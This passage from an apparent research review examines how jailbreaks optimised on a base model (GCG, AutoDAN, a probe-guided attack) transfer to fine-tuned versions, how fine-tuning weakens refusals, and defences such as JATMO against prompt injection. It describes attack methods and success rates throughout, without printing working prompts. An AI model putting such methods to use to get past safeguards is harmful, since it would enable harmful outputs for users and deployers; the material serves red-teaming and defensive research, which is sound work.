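*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) found much smaller changes in the same three fields. Paramkusham fine-tuned three models using LoRA with up to 15,000 examples per field, then sent them 200 harmful requests with no attack applied. For the two safety-trained models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the share of requests not refused rose by 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest rise was in Gemma after healthcare training, from 1.5 to 11.8 percent. The third model, TinyLlama,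 had refused none of the requests even before fine-tuning.

An earlier version of the paper reported that Llama's safety collapsed after fine-tuning on legal text, with the model failing to refuse 70.2 percent of requests. Paramkusham had detected refusals by searching for stock phrases with straight apostrophes, but the model often wrote "I can't" with a curly one, so the search missed those refusals. After he corrected this, the figure was 10.2 percent, compared with 8.5 percent before fine-tuning.

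### Training a model for one task only

Fine-tuning can also make a model harder to divert with a prompt injection. In *Jatmo*, Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023) attribute the success of these attacks partly to instruction tuning, the supervised fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. An instruction-tuned model may follow instructions wherever they appear, including in an email it is only supposed to summarise. Their method, JATMO, therefore starts from a model that has been pretrained but not instruction-tuned.

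To build a summariser, JATMO gives an instruction-following model the task prompt $P$ together with harmless inputs $D_i$ and collects its outputs $R_i$. JATMO then trains a base model to produce $R_i$ from $D_i$ alone. In use, the new model receives only the text to summarise. It has learned one way of transforming text and has not been trained to follow instructions. Across seven tasks, the best injections succeeded 87 percent of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo and less than 0.5 percent of the time against JATMO models.

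The method requires a separate model for every task, so the bank could use it to summarise incoming emails but not to run a chat assistant. It also protects only against prompt injection, because it doesn't train the model to refuse harmful requests.

In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (December 2025), Suri and McCrae tested JATMO against HOUYI, a framework that repeatedly varies and recombines injected instructions to find ones that work. They used JATMO to train three small models to summarise product reviews. Of the injected prompts, 72 told the models to add a particular word to the summary and 72 told them to reveal the date. On average, the injections succeeded 9.7 percent of the time against Qwen1.5-0.5B, 11.1 percent against Llama 2-7B and 25.0 percent against Qwen1.5-4B. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on the same reviews and summaries,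 followed every injection.

Training on a single task therefore gave no visible protection to a model that already followed instructions. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-3.5 Turbo is also far more capable, and a weak model may ignore an injection only because it lacks the ability to carry it out. Suri and McCrae suggest that the raw models still respond to some commands because their pretraining text includes tutorials and programming forums. Words such as "python" could make a model stop summarizing and write code.

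The JATMO models that wrote better summaries were also easier to divert, although three models are too few to establish a pattern. Suri and McCrae replaced HOUYI's automatic rewording with variants they had prepared in advance, so a fully adaptive attack might succeed more often.

### Why "fine-tuned" alone predicts little

Fine-tuning's effect on safeguards depends partly on the training method. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless examples, training all the weights raised the attack success rate from 6.2 to 75.4 percent, while LoRA lowered it to 2.4 percent. LoRA's advantage shrank with more data, and after 5,000 examples the rate was 44.8 percent. Yet the same 5,000 examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate only from 7.3 to 9.1 percent. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that ordinary LoRA training on medical questions, general instructions and mathematics weakened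 refusals substantially, so LoRA can't guarantee that safeguards survive.

Fine-tuning on medical data doesn't necessarily make a model safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 14 medical models and their general counterparts on harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, and found no significant safety benefit from medical training overall. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which uses medical conversations in Japanese, medical fine-tuning lowered Qwen3's safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 at 8 billion parameters and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32 billion.

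Even data added for safety can make a model refuse less. Paramkusham mixed responses from a preference dataset into the healthcare training, hoping to preserve refusals, but the share of requests that Gemma did not refuse rose by a further 44.7 points on average. Most responses in that dataset were helpful answers, not refusals, so they may have trained the model to comply.

Fine-tuning on harmful data clearly makes a model more vulnerable, and training all its weights on harmless data without refusals can too. Short LoRA training on a small domain dataset has barely changed vulnerability in tests so far. Adding refusals after fine-tuning can restore a model's safeguards, and training a raw model for a single task makes prompt injection harder. The starting model, the extent of the training and the presence of refusals in the data seem to matter more than whether the subject is medicine or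 law. A tester who knows only that the bank has fine-tuned Llama on its own records can't tell whether the assistant is easier or harder to attack than the original.

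## How well do attacks built on a base model work on its fine-tuned versions?

A tester who optimises prompts on the original Llama can expect some of them to work on the bank's assistant, but fewer than if the tester had optimised them on the assistant itself. Tan and colleagues measured the difference on 40 fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned eight safety-trained models from 2023 and 2024, with about 7 to 13 billion parameters each, separately on five datasets. The datasets were Alpaca, Dolly, two sets of programming tasks (CodeAlpaca and CodeEvol) and one of school mathematics (GSM8K). Fine-tuning adjusted all the weights in a single pass through the data.

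For each base model, the study ran GCG on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard list, and sent the resulting prompts to the five fine-tuned versions. The attack did not use their replies. For comparison, the study ran GCG directly on each fine-tuned version, with full access to its weights. Without an attack, the fine-tuned versions still refused nearly every request, so weakened refusals alone can't explain much of the attack's success.

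### How much of a GCG attack survives

The table gives success rates in percent. Every column of figures except the first is an average over the five fine-tuned versions. The last column shows a stronger attack, described later, which Tan and colleagues also built without access to the target.

| Base model | GCG on the base itself | GCG run on the fine-tuned versions | GCG transferred from the base | Transferred as a share of direct | Guided attack, transferred |
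|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45 | 47.4 | 24.4 | 51% | 69.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 24 | 29.6 | 9.4 | 32% | 62.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34 | 34.8 | 12.4 | 36% | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43 | 43.8 | 17.2 | 39% | 89.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 48 | 48.4 | 17.8 | 37% | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54 | 59.0 | 30.0 | 51% | 86.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 64 | 65.0 | 24.4 | 38% | 67.2 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 72 | 70.2 | 39.6 | 56% | 85.6 |

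On average, GCG attacks succeeded 49.8 percent of the time when built on the fine-tuned model itself and 21.9 percent when built on its base model, or about 44 percent as often. On two other lists of harmful requests, this ratio ranged from 30 to 59 percent, depending on the model.

Fine-tuning did not make the models harder to attack. A fresh GCG search succeeded about as often on the fine-tuned versions as on the base models, where it averaged 48 percent. The transferred prompts did worse because they were fitted to the base models' weights. The subject of the fine-tuning data made little difference. For Llama-2-7B, the transferred attack succeeded between 21 and 27 percent of the time on all five versions, including 25 percent on the mathematics version.

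These figures overstate how much fine-tuning weakened the attack, because the transfer success rate counts every prompt that failed on the base model as a failure, even if it works on the fine-tuned version. With Llama-2-7B, 55 of the 100 prompts failed on the base model. If one in ten of those worked on the fine-tuned version, the true success rate would be 29.9 percent instead of 24.4, and the gap to the direct attack would shrink from 23.0 to 17.5 points. The transfer success rate also can't exceed the success rate on the base model, so for Llama-2-13B even perfect transfer would have scored only 24 percent, 5.6 points below the direct attack.

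Dividing by the success rate on the base model avoids part of this problem. Of the prompts that worked on Llama-2-7B, about 54 percent also worked on an average fine-tuned version. The figure was 36 percent for Llama-3-8B and 55 percent for Baichuan2-7B.

On some models, readable prompts lost less of their effectiveness when transferred. AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks written in ordinary language, succeeded every time when run directly on the fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-7B and 78.6 percent of the time when transferred from the base model. On the Llama models, where AutoDAN was weaker to begin with, transferred prompts succeeded only about 40 percent as often as those built directly on the fine-tuned versions.

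Even a weak attack transferred from the base model can succeed more often than a direct attack that is poorly suited to the target. PAIR could query the fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B but never succeeded against them. Against these models, access to the base model's weights helped an attacker more than the ability to query the target.

### Does the attacker need the right base?

Tan and colleagues found that GCG prompts built on a fine-tuned model's own base consistently did better than prompts built on an unrelated one. The difference was especially clear when they ran GCG jointly on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, which is itself a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B. The resulting prompts succeeded 40.2 percent of the time on fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, but 0.6 percent on those of Llama-2-13B and 1.4 percent on those of Llama-3-8B, even though all three base models have the same developer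 and similar names.

The guided attack depended less on using the base model from which the target was fine-tuned. Prompts built on a different base often succeeded more than 60 percent of the time, although prompts built on the target's own base usually did better. In one exception, prompts built on Qwen-7B worked better against a fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B than against a fine-tuned Qwen-7B. Fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-7B were vulnerable to several attacks, so this result may be due more to the target's weakness than to any similarity between the two models. Prompts built on Llama-2-13B transferred worst, succeeding about 37 percent of the time on average against fine-tuned versions of other models.

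Tan and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could predict which prompts would transfer. They fine-tuned several copies of a base model, recorded which GCG prompts worked on both the base model and each copy, and trained a linear classifier to predict this from the base model's activations alone. They then tested the classifier on a fine-tuned version it had not seen. For Llama-2-7B, its accuracy was around 75 percent or higher from about the 15th layer onwards, even when the unseen version was the one fine-tuned on mathematics.

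Whether 75 percent accuracy is good depends on the test set. Only about a quarter of GCG prompts transfer from Llama-2-7B, so a classifier that always predicted failure would be right about 75 percent of the time on an unselected set. Tan and colleagues balanced the test set for a related classifier, and if they did the same here, that strategy would be right only 50 percent of the time. Some of the classifier's accuracy may also come from recognising prompts that never worked on either model, because a prompt counts as transferable only if it also works on the base model.

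### How a transferred attack beat a direct one

Tan and colleagues' guided attack, Probe-Guided Projection, uses these classifiers. It makes small edits to a population of candidate prompts and selects those that move the base model's activations both towards those of prompts that succeed on the base model and towards those of prompts that transfer to fine-tuned copies. GCG instead searches for prompts that make the base model begin its response by agreeing.

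The guided method, built on Llama-2-7B, succeeded on 69.6 percent of requests to the fine-tuned versions, while GCG with full access to those versions succeeded on 47.4 percent. The guided method beat direct GCG on all eight models. Direct GCG is therefore a weak baseline, since an attacker with the target's weights could run the guided method there too. Other attacks in the study support this. For example, SCAV, which is also guided by the model's activations, beat direct GCG on five of the eight models when transferred from the base.

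The guided attack succeeded on 87 percent of requests to the base model, Llama-2-7B, compared with 45 percent for GCG. It also retained more of its success on the fine-tuned versions, about 80 percent compared with GCG's 54. The two improvements are probably connected, since Angell and colleagues found transfer more likely for prompts that work more strongly on the source model.

The part of the method aimed at transfer seems to have contributed less than the rest. On the Alpaca version of Llama-2-7B, raising the weight on that part from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the success rate from 56 to 66 percent, but even at the lower weight the guided attack did far better than transferred GCG, which reached 26 percent. The edit-based search also helped, raising the success rate with the new objective to 69 percent, from 55 percent with GCG's style of search.

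The loss from transfer looks much smaller in better comparisons. AutoDAN run directly on the target beat the transferred guided attack on four models, by 2 to 11 points. For Llama-2-7B, Tan and colleagues also tested a version of the guided attack that could query the target. It averaged 79.4 percent, about 10 points more than the version without queries. Direct GCG beat transferred GCG by 20 to 41 points. The smaller figures probably still underestimate the loss. If the guided attack worked as well on the fine-tuned versions as it did on the original Llama-2-7B, full access would bring it to about 87 percent, and the loss would be about 17 points.

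Much of GCG's drop in success could therefore have been avoided without any access to the target. The joint attack on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna shows this most simply, because it kept GCG's search and only added a second model. Its success rate was 40.2 percent, compared with 24.4 percent for GCG on the base model alone, which closed about two-thirds of the gap to the direct attack.

To attack one fine-tuned version, the guided attack learned from the other four, which Tan and colleagues had trained from the same base with the same settings. A real attacker might not have such similar models to learn from, because a bank's private training could differ more. The attack still reached 59 percent on the Alpaca version when it learned only from the Dolly version. Changing the target's learning rate and number of training passes made little difference.

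Two annotators checked 50 of the answers that the judge had counted as successes on the Alpaca version. They found specific, usable harmful content in 37, while the other 13 were vague or incomplete but not gibberish. If that sample is typical, about 51 percent of requests to this model produced something usable, rather than the reported 69 percent.

### LoRA, preference training and quantisation

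Tan and colleagues repeated the guided attack on targets adapted in other ways, all using Alpaca. One method, LoRA, trained about 0.06 percent as many values as full fine-tuning. Across the eight bases, the attack succeeded on an average of 77.0 percent of requests after LoRA and 75.1 percent after full fine-tuning, and the rate with LoRA was at least as high on every model. These results are consistent with a smaller change to the weights leaving more of the base intact, but differences of one to four points on 100 requests could easily be chance.

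Preference training had a clearer effect. After supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, further training with RLHF lowered the average rate to 66.9 percent. The rate fell on all eight models, by between 5 and 13 points. The RLHF models had also had more training, so the drop may not be due to the preferences themselves.

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. It changed the success rate by at most 6 points in either direction, and the average stayed within 2 points of the original. A bank that compresses its assistant for deployment shouldn't count on the compression to stop a transferred attack.

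These results cover only the guided attack. GCG's prompts, which lost more than half their success after ordinary fine-tuning, might be more sensitive to any of these changes. The study also tested a defence that alters the base model before fine-tuning, which reduced transfer far more than preference training did.

### Medical and financial versions

None of the five datasets covers a professional field such as medicine, law or finance. Code and mathematics are specialised subjects, but the fine-tuning was light and the harmful requests were general. Pandey and colleagues had suitable legal, engineering and cybersecurity models, but they developed new attacks on each one instead of transferring prompts from the base model.

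The closest evidence comes from fingerprinting, which tests whether one model descends from another. A developer optimises unusual prompts on its own model, then checks whether they produce the same odd behaviour in a suspect model. The prompts are not jailbreaks, but researchers often find them with GCG or similar methods, so testing them on fine-tuned models shows how well prompts optimised this way keep working after fine-tuning.

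*ProFLingo* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) searched for text that would make Llama-2-7B give chosen wrong answers to 50 common-sense questions, such as that the sun rises in the north. Prompts found with GCG worked on the base model 90 to 96 percent of the time, depending on how the conversation was formatted. They worked 42 percent of the time on two medical models made from it, Meditron-7B and Asclepius. That is within the range of 20 to 68 percent for the other fine-tuned versions, and well above the 4 to 16 percent for unrelated models. In this test, medical fine-tuning did not weaken the attack more than other fine-tuning did.

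*SRAF* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks carried over far less well to a financial model. Its prompts, made using GCG with similar questions, worked 78 percent of the time on Llama-2-7B but only 2 percent on a version adapted to finance. They also worked 2 percent of the time on the mathematics model Llemma and never on a coding model. Results after preference training were mixed, as the prompts worked 34 percent of the time after direct preference optimisation and 80 percent after a form of RLHF.

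These results don't show that financial training protects a model better than medical training, because the two studies also got different results on Vicuna, a general chat model. Attacks on it succeeded 68 percent of the time in Jin and colleagues' study and 14 percent in Wang, Xu and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Jin and colleagues optimised each prompt for two conversation formats at once, which made it less dependent on the exact wording around it. When Wang, Xu and colleagues did something similar and added a smaller relative of the base model to the search, the success rate on Vicuna rose from 14 to 56 percent. On the finance model it rose only from 2 to 16 percent, so most of the loss in attack success remained.

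The amount of training matters as well as the subject. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on general data with deliberately aggressive settings and tested it along the way. The success rate of their own attack prompts fell from 96 to 62 percent after only 800 examples, then fell more slowly, with a low of 24 percent within 240,000 examples. A bank that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand customer-service records could therefore disrupt many prompts optimised on the original, though gentler training would probably disrupt fewer.

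All these prompts had to produce one particular wrong answer, and the base model had no safety training to overcome. A jailbreak can succeed with many different answers, which may make it more likely to survive fine-tuning, but it fails if the fine-tuned model refuses for any reason. The fingerprinting results are useful evidence of how fine-tuning affects optimised text, but a bank can't use them to estimate its own risk.

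Most fine-tuned models that people download keep traces of their base. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) optimised about 300 prompts per base so that the model slightly preferred one chosen word over another. With access to word probabilities, they recognised between 90 and 97 percent of the further-trained versions of each of five bases (463 versions in all), with almost no false matches. The versions they missed had mostly drifted far from the base and lost much of their general ability. But recognising a model only takes more agreement than chance across hundreds of prompts, whereas an attacker needs a particular prompt to work. *RAFP* (2025) also reports that fingerprints learned with one or two additional fine-tuning tasks still identified every model tested after three further rounds of training.

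Attacks can transfer better between models that share fine-tuning data than between models that share a base. *ThinkTrap* (2025) describes prompts that make a model produce extremely long answers, which runs up the operator's costs. Prompts built for a Llama model fine-tuned on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 transferred poorly within model families but well to models fine-tuned on the same data, including versions of Qwen. This fine-tuning teaches models to reason at length, which probably explains why the weakness follows the fine-tuning data. Refusals usually come from the base model's safety training, so attacks on them should be more likely to transfer between models that share a base.

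Fine-tuning can also train a model to resist attacks. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B against a collection of jailbreaks. The share of adversarial prompts the model complied with fell from 46 to 7 percent, and its general knowledge score barely changed. The training and test prompts came from the same collection, so a new kind of attack might succeed more often.

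### Earlier evidence from images and text classifiers

The idea that a fine-tuned model inherits its base model's weaknesses predates the work on chatbots. According to Tan and colleagues, a 2020 study of image classifiers was the first to show that altered images built on a pretrained model fool its fine-tuned versions more often than images built on other models. *Cross-domain Cross-architecture Black-box Attacks on Fine-tuned Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2022) dropped the assumption that the attacker has data from the target's own domain. The attacker had the source model's training data but knew only that the target was a fine-tuned model. In the harder of the paper's two settings, the target's architecture could also differ from the source model's.

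The method first trained a generator to produce images that mislead the source model. It then searched the generator's outputs by querying the target, using the source model's gradients to guide the search. The attack worked across several domains and architectures. Because it queried the target, the result shows how a source model can speed up a direct attack, but doesn't measure how well a finished attack transfers without queries. The domains were all kinds of image data, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a medical or legal chatbot.

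Xu and Wang showed in 2024 that adversarial phrases built on pretrained language models could also cause errors in classifiers fine-tuned from them. This was weaker evidence about jailbreaks than the later tests on chat models, because a jailbreak has to get a useful answer to a request the chatbot would otherwise refuse, which is harder than making a classifier choose the wrong label.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested models that take both images and text, and found that a jailbreak image transferred only to models highly similar to the one it was tuned on. An image tuned on eight highly similar models at once worked almost as well as possible on most of the other similar models, but failed on one whose training had an additional stage.

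*Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL-7B. An ordinary adversarial image succeeded 84.7 percent of the time on the base model and 3.5 percent after general fine-tuning of the language part. The paper counted an attempt as a success only if the answer opened with the exact agreeing phrase the attacker had aimed for. The fine-tuned model failed to refuse 91.0 percent of requests with the image and 45.4 percent without it. The paper attributes most of these failures to weaker safeguards after fine-tuning, but that explains only the 45.4 percent seen without the image. The image still seems to have doubled that rate, even though it rarely made the model open with the intended phrase.

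Safety fine-tuning that included the image-processing part of the model cut the success rate of ordinary attack images to zero by the strict measure. Wang, Wang and colleagues got around this by adding random noise to that part of the base model while optimising the image, to imitate the changes fine-tuning might make. They also added text telling the model how to begin its response. The combined attack succeeded at least 86.5 percent of the time on every fine-tuned version they tested. Without the noise, it succeeded 1.9 percent of the time on the fully fine-tuned safety model. The added text asks for the phrase that counts as success, which may inflate the 86.5 percent figure. But the image also had a large effect on its own, raising the share of toxic continuations from the same safety model from 15.1 to 58.2 percent in a separate test.

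These techniques have not worked as well for text. When Tan and colleagues adapted the noise method to GCG, the attack succeeded on 20.4 percent of requests to the fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, slightly less than GCG alone. They also adapted an image method that concentrates on the early layers of a network, which change little when an image classifier is fine-tuned. They found no similarly stable layers in the language models, and the adapted attack succeeded on only 1.8 percent of requests.

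## What decides whether the same prompt works on two models?

A prompt that works on the original Llama may fail on the bank's assistant because the two models represent prompts differently, or because fine-tuning shifted the internal signal behind refusals. The prompt may also fit the original's weights too closely, or the assistant may have had a type of safety training that better resists attacks. Success also depends on whether the attack changes the text a model reads or the activations inside it. Researchers have tested all these explanations, but mostly on models from different developers, so the results may not fully apply when the target is a fine-tuned copy of the source model.

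### Similar representations

At each layer, a model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers. Two models that represent prompts in similar ways might share weaknesses. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) tested this idea in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the newer version of their paper on jailbreak strength. They applied 33 jailbreaks to StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 attack prompts on 20 open models. Pairing each model as the source with every other model as the target gave 380 pairs.

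To measure similarity, they gave both models the same harmless prompts. For each prompt $i$, let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ other prompts whose representations lie closest to it in model A, and $N_B(i)$ the $k$ closest in model B. The similarity of the models is the average share of neighbours they have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose $k$ is 2 and the prompt asks for a bread recipe. In model A, its nearest neighbours are requests for a cake recipe and a pizza recipe. In model B, they are the same cake request and a question about wheat prices. One of the two neighbours matches, so this prompt scores 0.5. Scores above 0.5 were rare among the 20 models. The measure does not depend on how each model's space is oriented, because rotating all the representations together leaves every prompt's neighbours unchanged.

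Highly similar pairs of models never showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. If the same holds for fine-tuned models, a bank should expect attacks to carry over when its assistant closely resembles the original model, and can't rule them out even when the two differ a lot. Training one model to imitate another's harmless answers raised both similarity and transfer, so the link is more than a correlation across existing models.

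Angell and colleagues also found that jailbreaks asking the model to adopt a persona transferred far more often than those written in a cipher. They suggest that ordinary language acts on representations that many models share, while ciphers exploit the quirks of one model. A simpler explanation could be that many models can't read the cipher well enough to give a useful answer.

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, found a less consistent pattern with GCG. They tuned suffixes for 100 requests on each of 20 models and tried them on the others. Within families of related models, suffixes transferred more between more similar pairs (a correlation of 0.91), but between families they transferred less as similarity increased (−0.34).

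Both results may largely reflect how easy the targets are to attack. Mistral-7B and its relatives are nearly identical by the paper's measures, and most of them are easy targets. The Llama family is slightly less alike and mostly harder to attack. Pooling the two families produces a positive correlation even if similarity has no effect. Between families, Llama models resemble Qwen and Yi, which are also fairly hard targets, while the easy Mistral models resemble neither group. Together, these patterns would produce a negative correlation.

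Comparing different sources on the same target avoids this problem. The table gives success rates on OpenChat, a member of the Mistral family, with averages calculated from the full results in *AnchorRep*. The similarity scores compare how two models rank pairs of harmful prompts by closeness. A score of 1 means the rankings are the same.

| Where the suffixes came from | Similarity to OpenChat | Success on OpenChat |
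|---|---|---|
| OpenChat itself | 1.00 | 77% |
| Starling | 1.00 | 73% |
| Five other Mistral relatives | 0.80 to 0.97 | 45% on average |
| Twelve models outside the family | 0.10 to 0.61 | 42% on average |

Similarity made a large difference only when the two models were almost identical. Starling is a further-trained version of OpenChat, so this pair is the closest match in the study to a lightly fine-tuned assistant and its original. OpenChat's suffixes succeeded on 78 percent of requests to Starling, compared with 75 percent for Starling's own. Suffixes from the other Mistral relatives did barely better than suffixes from unrelated models.

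Suffixes succeeded about equally often on NeuralChat, another Mistral relative, whether they came from its own model family (73 percent) or from elsewhere (74 percent). NeuralChat probably answers many of these requests without any suffix.

Hermes-2's representations closely match those of its Mistral relatives, yet suffixes from Zephyr worked on it only 11 percent of the time, while its own suffixes worked on Zephyr 58 percent of the time. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't account for this difference. Hermes-2 is hard to attack with GCG. Even suffixes tuned directly on it succeeded only 9 percent of the time, so Zephyr's suffixes did no worse than its own. Wertheizer and colleagues left Hermes-2 out of their correlation; including it would have made the correlation 0.78.

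### The refusal direction

Whether the same prompt works on two models may depend less on how similar the models are overall than on the part of each model that produces refusals. Researchers find a model's "refusal direction" by subtracting its average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones. Adding this vector to the activations can make the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it can make the model answer harmful ones.

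Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used this direction to study GCG. They ran the attack 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, starting from different random seeds, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. The four models were Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. If $a$ is the activation for the bare request and $a'$ the activation for the request with the suffix, the two main quantities are

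$$\text{refusal connectivity} = a\cdot v, \qquad \text{suffix push} = a\cdot v - a'\cdot v.$$

Connectivity is how strongly the request activates the refusal direction, and push is how far the suffix reduces that activation. Push predicted success on all four models. An increase of one standard deviation in push was associated with about three times the odds of success on Llama 3.2 and 21 to 37 times the odds on the other three, with the other measures held at their averages. Requests with higher connectivity were harder to jailbreak, except on Llama 3.2, where the effect was not clear. Movement at right angles to the refusal direction was associated with more success on two models and less on the other two. Similarity in meaning between requests accounted for less than 5 percent of the variation in success.

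Nearly all this evidence concerns transfer between requests on the same model. For transfer between models, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues analysed only Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Push and connectivity had similar effects when suffixes transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. In the other direction, no effect was statistically significant, probably because so few suffixes worked.

Part of the correlation is also unsurprising, since a model about to answer a request tends to show less of its refusal signal. Changing the attack is a better test. When the researchers added a reward for push to GCG's objective, success on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4 to 2.1 percent at the best of six settings, but two settings lowered it. They also reworded requests to change their connectivity. The correlations with success had the expected sign but were weak, at −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2.

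Other kinds of jailbreak may work in a similar way. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that a vector extracted from one class of jailbreaks could make quite different classes less effective. Tan and colleagues suggest that prompts transfer to fine-tuned models when they push activations out of the region where safety training takes effect. Their classifier's accuracy of about 75 percent fits this idea but doesn't test it, because the classifier could be using any difference between the prompts.

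A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how fine-tuning could weaken a suffix. In the source model, the refusal direction is $v = (1, 0)$. A request with activation $a$ has a refusal score $a \cdot v$ of 5, and the model refuses whenever the score is above 2. The suffix moves the activation by $(-4, 0)$, which lowers the score to 1, so the model answers. Fine-tuning rotates the refusal direction by an angle $\theta$, to $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. If the suffix still moves the activation by $(-4, 0)$, it now lowers the score by only $4\cos\theta$.

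| Model | Score of bare request | Push | Score with suffix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | Answers |
| Direction rotated by 30° | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | Answers |
| Direction rotated by 60° | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Refuses |
| Rotated by 60°, refusals weakened | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | Answers |

The small rotation weakens the suffix's push, but the attack still works. The large rotation halves the push, and the attack fails. In the last row the push is just as weak, but fine-tuning has also lowered the score of the bare request, so the attack works again. A tester who looked only at the result would think the suffix had transferred perfectly. Real fine-tuning could also change how far the suffix moves the activation, which the example holds fixed.

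### Overfitting to the source

A GCG suffix may exploit details of its source model's weights that no other model shares. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025), Lin and colleagues attribute the limited transfer of optimised text between models to this kind of overfitting. Overfitting would also explain why GCG prompts were less than half as successful on Tan and colleagues' fine-tuned models, while a new GCG search on those models worked as well as it had on the originals.

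In the comments on the Alignment Forum post *Jailbreak steering generalization*, a reader asked why GCG suffixes had succeeded only about 3 percent of the time on Vicuna-13B, when the original GCG paper had reported over 95 percent. The researchers replied that they had reused existing suffixes without retuning them for the model and the request. Since both had changed, we can't tell from the gap which change mattered more.

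If overfitting is the cause, a suffix that GCG has optimised less well might transfer better. Wertheizer and colleagues found some support for this on Mistral-7B. They tried each of 15 suffixes on 29 requests it had not been tuned for. Suffixes with a high final loss, meaning GCG had optimised them poorly, succeeded 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 46.3 percent for the others. Every test targeted Mistral-7B, so this is evidence about transfer between requests, not between models.

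The evidence is also thin. The averages imply that only three of the 15 suffixes had a high loss, and one of them succeeded on 93 percent of the requests. The suffixes came from five source models, so a suffix's high loss may partly reflect its source model. The paper's main text, unlike its appendix, reports little variation with loss.

In a second test, Wertheizer and colleagues stopped GCG after different numbers of steps. Suffixes from 10 steps succeeded on 30 percent of new requests to Mistral-7B, and suffixes from 500 steps on 36 percent. Further optimisation therefore helped slightly, whereas overfitting to the original request should have lowered the success rate. Mistral may have answered some of the 30 percent even without a suffix.

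Even a clear result here would not answer the bank's question, because a suffix can work on many different requests and still depend on one model's weights.

### The kind of safety training

The target model's safety training can matter more than its relation to the source model. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), Meade, Patel and Reddy tested adversarial suffixes on 13 open models and found that transfer between them was poor and inconsistent. Models given preference training for safety were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with suffixes tuned directly on them. Models given supervised safety training refused many harmful requests but were easy to jailbreak with a suffix. Most suffixes tuned on these models also worked on new harmful requests from five subject areas.

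Preference training doesn't guarantee such strong resistance, however. Zephyr's developers used direct preference optimisation, yet GCG succeeded on 65 percent of requests when Wertheizer and colleagues ran it directly on Zephyr. Llama-2-7B-Chat's RLHF covered safety, but one of Zou and colleagues' suffixes still worked on most requests. The behaviour being rewarded probably matters as much as the training method, because a developer can reward helpful answers without rewarding refusals.

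The bank's assistant doesn't fit neatly into either of Meade and colleagues' groups because it is a preference-trained model that then gets supervised training on customer-service records, which may contain no refusals. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, light supervised training of this kind left models about as hard to attack with GCG as before. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that training all the weights more aggressively could remove much of the protection.

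### Attacks on text and attacks on activations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that transfer depends on where the attack acts. They argue that input attacks, which change the text or image a model receives, can transfer between models, but that representation attacks, which change the activations inside a model, transfer only if the models' internal geometry lines up.

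The proof uses two networks that compute the same function from different representations. The first turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and outputs $w\cdot\phi(x)$. The second uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the output weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel in the second network's output, so any change to the input has the same effect on both outputs.

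Now add a vector $\delta$ to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$. For an attack of limited size, the best $\delta$ on the first network points along $w$. If $Q$ is a rotation, the share of the effect that transfers is

$$\frac{w\cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2}=\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. With a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, this share averages zero and has a typical size of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. For the 4,096 dimensions common in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, that is about 1.2 percent of the original effect, and half the time it goes in the wrong direction.

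Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on language models with soft prompts, which are lists of vectors that an attacker feeds to a model in place of words. They tuned 80 vectors on one model and tried them on independently developed models with the same number of dimensions. The attacks mostly failed to make those models more harmful.

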